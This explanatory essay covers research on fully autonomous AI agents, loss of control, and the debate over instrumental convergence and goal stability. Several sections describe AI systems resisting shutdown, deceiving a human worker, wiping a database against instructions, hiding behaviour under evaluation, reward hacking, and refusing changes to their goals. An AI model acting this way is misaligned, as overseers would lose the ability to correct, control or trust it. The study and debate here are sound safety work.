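# Research on fully autonomous AI agents as a safety strategy

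## What "fully autonomous" means and how studying such agents might reduce risk

Research on fully autonomous AI agents as a safety strategy means studying AI systems that can act without human direction before anyone depends on them. Supporters argue that learning early how such systems behave lowers the risk of losing control of them later. Critics reply that the research speeds up a dangerous technology, that nobody can do it safely once the systems are capable enough, or that researchers should build less autonomous AI instead. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because people use the same terms differently. "Fully autonomous" has two quite different meanings, "loss of control" has several, and people often mean different activities by "the research".

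### Agents and levels of autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter (software that runs code). Most recent agents consist of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, inside ordinary software that carries out the model's choices and feeds the results back to it. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket for a user rather than just list the trains, as a chatbot would.

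Definitions of AI agents differ in detail. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face (2025), defines them as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning programs that work out what to do in circumstances their programmers could not fully foresee. The paper also sorts systems into five levels by how much the model determines what the program does, and this scale is more useful than the definition. The paper illustrates each level with a line or two of code, but a household errand, such as moving a dentist's appointment, can illustrate them equally well.

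| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine | Moving the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The whole course of the program | The model drafts a polite message. The program displays it and the patient sends it. |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | How each path works | The model sorts an email from the practice as "rebooking" or "bill". A programmer has already written what happens in either case. |
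| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | What the functions do | The model picks the calendar search and fills in "weekday mornings in March". The program lists the free times and stops. |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, in what order, and when to stop | Which functions exist | The model checks the calendar, finds the practice full on Thursday, tries the following week, books a time and stops. |
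| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus new code that it writes and runs | Nothing, once the request is in | No function exists for catching cancellations. The model writes a script that checks the booking page every minute, runs it and takes the first opening. |

A multi-step agent can surprise its user only by combining functions that somebody chose to include. An agent that writes and runs its own code can do things that nobody listed in advance. For example, the cancellation script could check the booking page so often that the page stops working for other patients. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop agents that write and run their own code.

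Their scale and their text define full autonomy differently. The scale counts any system that creates and executes new code, while the text refers to code "beyond predefined constraints". Everyday coding agents already meet the looser definition. A coding agent that runs inside a sealed-off computer with no network connection doesn't meet the stricter one, however skilled it is. The stricter definition is more useful here because it considers the limits around an agent as well as what the agent can do.

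*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy by what the user still has to do. It describes five user roles, in order of increasing agent autonomy. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent. A consultant leaves the work to the agent and gives preferences when asked. The last two roles are approver and observer. The multi-step dentist agent could fit several of these levels, since one developer might have it ask the patient to confirm the new time, while another might let it book without asking and leave the patient to find the change in the calendar. In this framework, the developer sets an agent's autonomy, which need not rise with its capability. For example, an agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator is highly autonomous but can affect very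 little.

A team can study a highly capable agent under close human control, but the findings may not apply when the agent acts without that control.

### Acting alone and choosing one's own goal

Both scales describe operational autonomy, the ability to carry out a given goal without human guidance. Even at the top of either scale, the patient supplies the goal. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig uses "full autonomy" for something more demanding, the ability to decide one's own final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Skill at tasks such as writing scripts does not give an agent this ability. An agent that had it might decide that booking dental appointments was not worthwhile.

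In an intermediate case that causes much confusion, a system ends up with a goal that nobody gave it and that it did not choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had left the agent with a slightly wrong target, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. Worries about present systems mostly concern unintended goals of this sort in agents with a lot of operational autonomy. Evidence about such goals bears only indirectly on whether an AI could decide its own final goal.

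### Loss of control and existential risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This would include a world in which people survive but live under arrangements they can never change.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. This definition is close to that of Bengio and colleagues, but others are much broader. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the stricter definition with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It mentions a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the European wording,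 but not under the stricter one, because people had no trouble regaining control. People may therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether loss of control has already happened, because they define it differently.

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard example. They derived these degrees from a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 of the scenarios were concrete enough for a cost estimate. A threshold of about $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from a United States government risk assessment, separates deviations from bounded loss of control.

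The degrees are useful, but the measurement behind them is weak. Each scenario is supposed to have a severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and a persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. Their plot therefore cannot show a harm that is severe but easy to interrupt, or mild but hard to interrupt. They also left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Yet *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that a permanent loss of control could leave humanity marginalised indefinitely rather than extinct. That outcome would be existential by the definition above, but it has no clear place among the 12 scenarios.

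Loss of control can also be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. Passive loss of control involves no resistance from the systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as people handing important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or losing the incentive to oversee them. Researchers have focused mostly on active, unintended loss of control, and tests of agents mainly examine that kind, so even an excellent testing programme would leave passive loss of control largely unexamined.

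Finally, losing control of an AI system is different from losing the ability to steer the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues, with some justification, that writers often imply that the first leads to the second without making clear how. It also notes that people could lose the ability to steer the world through disruption alone, without any AI taking control. An agent that escapes its test computer is out of somebody's control, but whether that threatens humanity depends on what the agent can do next and what people can do about it.

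### Three activities that share a name

Studying autonomous agents can mean measuring agents that already exist. In an autonomy evaluation, a researcher gives an agent a task, leaves it to act by itself and records what happens. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential account of such testing, distinguishes whether a model has a dangerous capability from whether it has a propensity to use that capability for harm. Both are worth measuring, because an agent that could copy itself to a new server but shows no tendency to do so poses a different problem from one that keeps trying and failing.

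Studying fully autonomous agents can also mean building agents that are more autonomous than existing ones to see how they behave. Shevlane and colleagues treat this as a hazard in its own right. They distinguish between applying a known method to an existing model and doing work in which producing the dangerous capability would itself be a research contribution. They compare the second kind to "gain-of-function" research in virology, where scientists give a virus new properties and study the result.

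The remaining activity is theoretical work, which does not require running an agent. For instance, researchers study what incentives a training process creates, or whether agents with very different final goals would seek the same means.

An argument for one of these activities does not automatically support the others, and much of the debate goes wrong by assuming that it does. Measuring and building also overlap. A model may have abilities that show up only with better prompts, further training or better tools, so a careful evaluator tries to bring them out. An evaluator who writes better control software for an old model, and finds that it can now work alone for hours, has both measured the model's abilities and built a more autonomous agent.

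### What must hold, and what it costs

For any of this research to reduce existential risk, four things have to be true in sequence:

1. The study is informative: it shows how the agents really behave, or would behave.
2. The finding is true of later systems, the ones that could actually cause a catastrophe.
3. Someone with the power to change something acts on it.
4. The action helps.

Each of these links can fail. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call behaviour that undermines control a major challenge to safety testing in practice. A result that holds for the model tested may also not hold for its successors, since some capabilities emerge only at greater scale. Shevlane and colleagues say that a sufficiently worrying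 result should lead a developer to delay or pause a training run, but a recommendation cannot make developers do so. Even if developers act, training a model until it passes the test may produce one that passes without being any safer.

All four links must hold, so moderate doubts about each compound quickly. If, for illustration, each link had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Those odds could still be well worth having when the stakes are this high. But many defences of the research stop after showing that an experiment is informative, which settles only one link.

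Studying such agents also carries three risks. First, it can speed up AI progress, because published results show what is possible, test questions can serve as training material, and anyone can copy techniques for drawing out an ability. Second, the study itself can cause accidents. Shevlane and colleagues note that evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-4 used it to generate deceptive messages to a worker on the errand platform TaskRabbit, and they warn that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself could let it do so. Third, people may trust a clean result too much and deploy a system they would otherwise have held back.

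These harms can occur even if part of the chain fails. A new technique speeds up progress whether or not any regulator reads the paper. False reassurance is worse still, because it arises when one of the first two links fails but the third holds, so someone acts on a misleading finding.

The three activities also have different risks and limits. Theory carries almost no risk of accident, but its conclusions may fit no real system. Measuring existing agents is comparatively cheap and safe, but the results may not apply to later systems. Building more autonomous agents would give more relevant results, because the agents studied would be more like the ones people fear, but for the same reason it would do more to speed up the development of such agents and increase the risk of accidents. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for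 Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate studies partly on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test, and conclude that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve a high degree of it for the most dangerous properties. If that is right, the experiments that would be most informative about the worst cases should not be run.

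### Before which deployment?

The strategy is to study agents before deployment, which usually means putting a system into operation for real users. The moment of deployment is harder to identify for AI models than for most products, because AI companies use their models internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The paper stresses that internally deployed systems already do real work, often with fewer safeguards than public products. Such a system may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines internal deployment by task. Under its definition, a model is internally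 deployed if it does privileged work such as AI research or generating training data, even when the public can use the same model.

Testing just before public release comes too late for some dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists theft of the model, misuse by employees, and agents that sabotage research or copy themselves to outside computers during internal use. Training is also harder to undo than use, because a company can switch off a service, but somebody can steal a trained model as soon as it exists.

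A case from early 2026 shows how much the meanings of "deployment" can differ. In the system card (a published account of a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24. According to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Anthropic then gave the model to a small number of partners for cyber defence and did not release it generally. If deployment means general release, all of this happened before deployment, including weeks of work inside Anthropic.

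Legal definitions of deployment also vary. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds that most of the definitions it examined allow a broader reading of "deploy" than public release. Kwon and Casper note that California's law on advanced AI explicitly covers internal use, whereas enforcement under a 2025 federal bill would begin only when a system leaves the company. The broader reading makes more sense for a strategy that depends on learning early, because an agent that has spent two months writing its developer's training code has already had the opportunity to do harm, even if no customer has ever seen it.

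## How the argument that autonomy threatens human control developed

People feared that machines would escape human control long before anyone could build an AI agent, but their reasons have changed over the decades. Early writers pointed to the speed and intelligence of machines, and later writers to the logic of pursuing a goal. Since about 2023, much of the argument has been about how training affects language models. These reasons depend on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

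### Turing, Wiener and Good

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the subject in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk from May 1951. A common view, which goes back to Ada Lovelace in the nineteenth century, was that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that computers follow orders, but he pointed out that the people giving the orders may not foresee the results, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination. He thought machines might one day think better than people. Even if people kept them subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he expected humanity to feel humbled. He did not ask whether the machines would let people turn them off. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline of early ideas that quotes another 1951 text, in which Turing expected machines to take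 control at some stage because they would outstrip human powers, but did not explain why they would use those powers to take control.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained why an off switch might not help even if the machine did not resist being turned off. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) observed that machines act faster than people can follow, so human criticism may arrive long after it matters. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. An operator with a working switch may likewise not know when to use it. In Wiener's example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped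 six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that, before starting such a machine, people had better make certain that its purpose is what they truly want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He also described a case where they could hardly be certain, a machine that decides when to launch missiles. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. AI researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

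I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reproduces the passage, including Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

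A few years earlier, Good (1962) had noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, and he also wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations. His brief remark about selfishness is the closest any of these early writers came to the later argument, in which a machine works against its operators without having a survival instinct.

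### From a goal to resistance

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its modern form. He predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves, resist changes to their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and argued that they would operate unless something counteracted them.

Omohundro reached this conclusion through economics. A system maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a value and picks the action with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. Omohundro argued in a conference talk on the paper, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that any system that fails to act this way can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. A system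 able to rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them, so Omohundro expected powerful systems to end up as ideal maximisers, however their designers first built them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) separated two claims. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be, so a very intelligent system need not be wise or kind. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this tendency, because people have good reason to file a tax return without feeling a drive to do so.

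More importantly, he doubted part of Omohundro's route. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or refuses all bets, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs, and ironing them out takes effort. If so, the pressure to become an ideal maximiser is weaker than Omohundro supposed, and the conclusion needs premises that do without it. A version that does so looks like this:

1. The agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to achieve its goal.
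2. For most goals that extend into the future, the agent will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its goal and has more resources.
3. The agent is capable enough to recognise this and to act on it.
4. Nothing else in its goals or its situation outweighs these advantages.

It follows that the agent will tend to resist shutdown, resist changes to its goal and gather resources. (Whether it would in fact keep its goal is a dispute of its own.)

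Bostrom attached several qualifications that popular versions of the argument omit. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. An agent may not find it worth the effort to gather more resources if it has no easy way to do so or has equally powerful rivals. But a modest goal is a weaker safeguard than it looks. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. It would do this only if checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about, which is one reason not to treat the example as a forecast.

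### The chess robot

Omohundro's own example, told most fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot that values only winning chess games against good players. Some invented numbers show how such a goal leads the robot to resist being unplugged. Suppose it would win another 10,000 games if it kept running, and its owner is walking over to unplug it. It can try to block her, with a 1% chance of success, but trying would lose it the equivalent of 5 wins. Trying gives an expected 100 wins (0.01 × 10,000) minus 5, or 95, and doing nothing gives none, so the robot tries to block her.

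In general, if *N* is the number of future wins at stake, *q* the chance that resistance works and *c* the number of wins lost by resisting, then resisting increases the robot's expected wins whenever *q* × *N* is greater than *c*. The robot's goal doesn't include the owner's welfare. If injuring her raised *q* from 1% to 2%, the expected wins from resisting would double before subtracting *c*, and the injury wouldn't count as a loss. The robot would have this reason to injure her even if it neither feared death nor disliked her.

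Designers could give the robot some value for letting people shut it down, but Burden et al. describe a result by Soares and colleagues that shows why this is difficult. If shutdown is worth too little, the robot still resists. If it is worth too much, the robot has a reason to make people press the button. If the designers get the balance exactly right, the robot can take large risks and force a shutdown whenever those risks turn out badly.

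The argument is weaker for a robot whose goal extends only to the end of the current game, because *N* is then at most 1 and resistance is rarely worthwhile. The robot must also be able to represent the plug and affect the person who reaches for it. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program can't do this. It searches only through chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search, so extra computing power would never lead it to the plug. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro's example misleads anyone who pictures one. But the objection doesn't apply to an agent that can run commands on the computer that hosts it, because such an agent can act on the process that keeps it running. What a system can represent and do therefore matters at least as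 much as how intelligent it is.

### Could developers leave agency out?

If the danger comes from systems that pursue goals in the world, developers could choose not to build them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which criticized a research group that was trying to design a "friendly" superintelligent agent. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

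Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. In his description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The tool then displays and explains the result, whereas the agent carries out the action. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can choose to build a tool. Karnofsky thought that the tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI, since nearly all existing software already worked that way. He also noticed that Omohundro's 2008 paper defined AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, which put the disputed premise, that AI would be an agent, into the definition.

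Some critics doubted that tools would be safe. A person who approves a plan has to rely on a summary, which may omit the most important drawback. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, adds that the AI is itself one of the resources its user controls. If asked for the best way to run a business, a very capable tool might recommend putting itself in charge. This is a weaker worry than the chess robot because a person would still have to accept the plan, but people often accept such recommendations.

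The more damaging reply was that people would not keep using tool AIs. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that the people who build and buy tools will face pressure to replace them with agents.

Gwern's economic reason is that a human who must approve an AI's work becomes the bottleneck. If an AI takes 60 minutes to write a change to a program and a person takes 20 minutes to review it, even an infinitely fast AI would cut the job only from 80 minutes to 20, a fourfold gain. More generally, if people account for a share *h* of the total time, no improvement in the AI can speed up the whole job by more than a factor of 1/*h*. The better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Human review may also begin to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human judgement at first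 helped a good deal. By around 2007, Gwern notes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern's other reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to look something up will learn more from the same effort. Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent could always decline to act and merely answer questions. The proof assumes, as Gwern admits, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. It also compares the best possible systems, so it does not show that a developer with a fixed budget gets more by training an agent.

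Karnofsky had anticipated a race for power. He argued that someone reckless enough to release a powerful agent to gain an advantage would not stop to apply any theory of friendly AI, so the remedy was security against such people. That's a fair point against the Singularity Institute, but it works less well against Gwern's version, in which nobody has to be reckless. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay wrote that in his own work, once a script answers a question reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

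Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, offered another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured advanced AI as a large and growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents and another design chips, while others developed new services. He argued that such a collection could do everything people wanted from a superintelligent agent, and could speed up its own development, without any single system having a long-term goal. Drexler did not deny that people could build dangerous agents, and in a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote of agent-focused concerns that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

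### How the predictions compare with the agents of 2026

Gwern's economic prediction has proved the most accurate. Ordinary coding agents now write and run their own code, and companies sell agents because customers want finished work. The human approval that Karnofsky had in mind is now a setting that users can often switch off.

Karnofsky was right that AI could acquire very general abilities without being given a goal in the world, which his critics found hard to believe. Language models did so largely by learning to predict text. In April 2023, a forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, compared the two sides' predictions. Calling it a draw would have been reasonable then, because models could do a great deal but mostly just responded to questions. One participant remarked that Karnofsky's own views had changed a lot since 2012. Calculating and executing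 also remain literally separable, since a developer can still remove the software that carries out a model's choices, though developers mostly choose to keep it.

The success of text prediction is evidence against Gwern's stronger claim, that serious intelligence would have to come from agency. But it doesn't fully support the idea of a pure tool, because much of the text that models learn from records people pursuing goals. Gwern writes that the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model, proved so good at imitating agents. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, has since added to what prediction alone achieved.

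Drexler's picture fits how people use these systems better than how companies build them. Most agents work on bounded tasks, and developers often divide a job among several agents with separate roles. But the same general model usually runs all of those agents, so a flaw in it can appear in every one, including any agent assigned to check the others.

### When people supply the planning

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith restated the case for concern without assuming that AI systems are ideal maximisers. He first circulated his argument in 2021 and published a shorter version as *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2025). It concerns systems that meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans towards objectives using a model of the world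 (planning). Their models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or losing power over people (strategic awareness). Instrumental convergence gives such a system a reason to seek power if its objectives are wrong.

The conditions are more useful than a single scale of autonomy, because a system can meet one without the others. A model that designs proteins better than any biologist may make no plans, and an office assistant may plan competently but have no information about how its operators could stop it.

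But a catastrophe can happen even if the AI doesn't meet all three, because people can supply the planning and strategic awareness themselves. An intelligence agency, for example, could have a system that is excellent at breaking into computers and manipulating public opinion but has no objectives of its own. Officials would choose the targets, decide when to hide and work out how to respond to resistance. If they ended up in permanent control of everyone else, the result would count as an existential catastrophe, even though nobody had lost control of the AI.

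The officials and the AI together satisfy Carlsmith's conditions, so the objection only moves some of the agency from the AI to people. This makes a practical difference. Police can arrest conspirators, and people who coordinate an attack leave messages and payments that others can find. People also get tired, change sides and refuse orders, and they can direct only so many systems at once. An autonomous agent removes those limits. The objection therefore shows that autonomy is not necessary for catastrophe, but not that it adds no danger. It also means that a world restricted to tool AI would still face serious risks, and that studying autonomous agents does little to prevent people from misusing AI.

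### From ideal agents to trained models

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly reasoned about agents with a definite goal, such as winning at chess. Developers don't write such a goal into a language model. They adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, then train it further on responses that people prefer and on tasks it can pass or fail. As companies turned these models into agents after 2023, the argument moved from what an ideal agent would do to what this training produces.

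Burden et al. had already questioned whether advanced AI must maximise expected utility, since people are the most generally intelligent creatures known and do not obviously do so. The training process in reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, but the resulting model may simply have habits that earned high scores, without consistently pursuing the score or anything else.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the newer argument that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its engineers want that. One way to spell out the reasoning is that hard tasks involve obstacles, and models that keep trying ways around them finish more tasks, so training strengthens persistence. A restriction on what the agent may do, or a person telling it to stop, can also be an obstacle.

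The argument depends mostly on this last step, which is also its least secure. Developers can also train a model to treat a human instruction differently from a software fault, and they try to. Whether that training holds in unfamiliar situations, over long tasks and in more capable models is an empirical question. Omohundro's argument, by contrast, left little to measure for anyone who accepted that powerful systems would become maximisers.

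The older reasoning still applies to systems that fall well short of the ideal. The comparison between *q* × *N* and *c* requires only that an agent sometimes judges plans by their later results and recognises that a shutdown would spoil those results. A language-model agent can do this during one task and behave differently in the next. An agent moving a dentist's appointment has only one booking at stake, and no reason to keep running once it has made it. An agent that manages a company's computers for a year would have much more at stake. The thesis alone does not establish how often trained models reason this way or how strongly it affects what they do.

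The thesis does establish that a harmless goal is poor evidence of a harmless agent. Bostrom also inferred that a system may cooperate as long as cooperation serves its goal and stop when its situation changes. Such a system and a safe one would both behave well under supervision, so good behaviour in supervised tests does not distinguish them.

Wiener's argument holds even if no one ever builds maximisers. His bottle factory does damage because it follows a slightly wrong instruction for too long, without any plan to resist anyone. Gwern's economic argument does not require maximisers either, since it concerns what people choose to buy and how much checking they are willing to pay for. In both cases the likely failure is passive loss of control, which most tests of agents do not cover.

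## Whether a fully autonomous AI would keep its final goal

The argument that agents will resist human control assumes that their final goals stay the same. Omohundro's chess robot would be less worrying if its goal of playing chess might change. Omohundro and Bostrom expected advanced agents to protect their final goals. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the predominant view among writers on the long-term risks of AI, but thinks it is wrong. The dispute matters for testing because a test can only examine the goal an agent has at the time.

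### The argument for a fixed goal

Suppose an agent's final goal is to protect a forest of 1,000 hectares, and a timber company offers to rewrite the goal so that the agent will maximise logging income instead. The argument that the agent will refuse goes like this:

1. The agent ranks its possible actions by how well it expects each one to serve its final goal.
2. Accepting a new final goal is one of those actions, so the agent ranks it in the same way, by the goal it has when it decides.
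3. An agent with a new goal will work towards the new goal, so the old one will usually do worse.
4. The agent therefore ranks the change below keeping its goal, and refuses.

Suppose the agent expects 900 hectares of forest to be standing in fifty years if it keeps its goal. If it accepts the offer, it expects 200 hectares and $40 million. The agent would value the money after its goal changed, but it makes the decision using its current goal, which gives the money no value, so it compares only 900 hectares with 200.

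Totschnig calls this the finality argument. He also gives a shorter version, in which an agent could justify replacing its final goal only by appealing to a higher goal, which by definition does not exist.

The argument covers only changes that the agent foresees and chooses. It doesn't rule out a developer retraining the agent, or the agent changing its subgoals, for instance from planting trees to cutting firebreaks. Bostrom also listed exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or discard a part of its goal that is unlikely to be worth the storage it uses. Häggström (2021) gives a more extreme case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A stronger AI orders a paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The stronger AI will make and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup>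 paperclips if the maximiser obeys, but will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser obeys because doing so will result in more paperclips.

In all these cases, changing the final goal serves the old one. The cases disprove the claim that a rational agent never changes its final goal, but not the reasoning behind that claim.

### Totschnig's reply

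Totschnig takes his demanding sense of autonomy from Kant, who described it as giving oneself the law. By that standard a paperclip maximiser is not autonomous, however powerful it becomes. He argues that a fully autonomous AI is possible in principle but does not claim that anyone could build one today.

He begins with two objections to the finality argument that he considers inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate aims, so perhaps machines could too. Defenders of the argument can answer that evolution left people with a jumble of motives and no definite final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine one. The second is that reconsidering one's goals seems to be a sign of intelligence. Defenders can answer that this may be only a human trait.

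He mainly objects to the assumption that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes. He argues that an agent's beliefs affect both what its goal means and whether it considers the goal valid.

The argument about meaning starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip once a superintelligence has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If the AI decides that it isn't, it has no reason to fill the universe with bent wire. Stating the goal in more technical terms only postpones the problem, because those terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone told today to conserve phlogiston, which chemists once believed burning things gave off, would have to dismiss the order as meaningless or guess what whoever gave it would have wanted had they known that phlogiston doesn't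 exist. Totschnig accepts that the wording of a goal may never change. But he thinks that nobody can predict how a superhuman AI will come to understand the words, and that for practical purposes it therefore decides its own goal.

Totschnig's argument about validity is more ambitious. He thinks a general AI would understand what goals are, and that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves. Such an AI would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about where values come from, but he expects the AI to change its original goal whether it finds values in the world, in reason, in its own evolution or in its own will.

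Totschnig calls the argument about validity incontrovertible and admits that the one about meaning is partly speculative, but the argument about validity seems the more speculative of the two. Defenders hold that a final goal needs no value to support it, so insisting that every goal needs one assumes that they are wrong. An agent might also learn that its goal has no justification and not care. Häggström imagines an AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still have no reason to care. Moral knowledge would certainly change its goal only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical of them, but he grants that together they would defeat most of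 his case.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that an AI which did so had never had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until something worthier came along. He concedes that this reply is somewhat circular. It also means that no AI could be a counterexample, since any AI that changed its goal on reflection would be judged never to have had the right kind of final goal. The useful question is whether the systems people build have goals of that kind at all.

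### How computers represent goals

In a commentary on Totschnig's paper, also from 2020, the computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees with him that people are likely to build AI systems that change their goals, but she bases this conclusion on how such systems make decisions.

The finality argument treats a goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for the agent to maximise. Dennis points out that many AI systems work differently. In AI planning, a goal is usually a state to bring about, such as having enough paperclips, and the system has either reached it or not. Such systems needn't have any final goal. (They are not fully autonomous in Totschnig's sense either, because there is no generally accepted way for them to add new goals of their own.)

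Even a system with a utility function may not maximise it. If time is short, it may take the first action that is good enough, and it may prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher average payoff. This weakens step 4. If the forest agent accepts any plan that should keep 800 hectares standing, it could accept one that keeps 820 and also rewrites part of its goal.

Dennis adds that an agent might change its goal by accident, since no agent has a perfect model of the world. The finality argument is about changes the agent foresees, so this possibility doesn't refute it, but accidental changes matter just as much to anyone relying on the goal.

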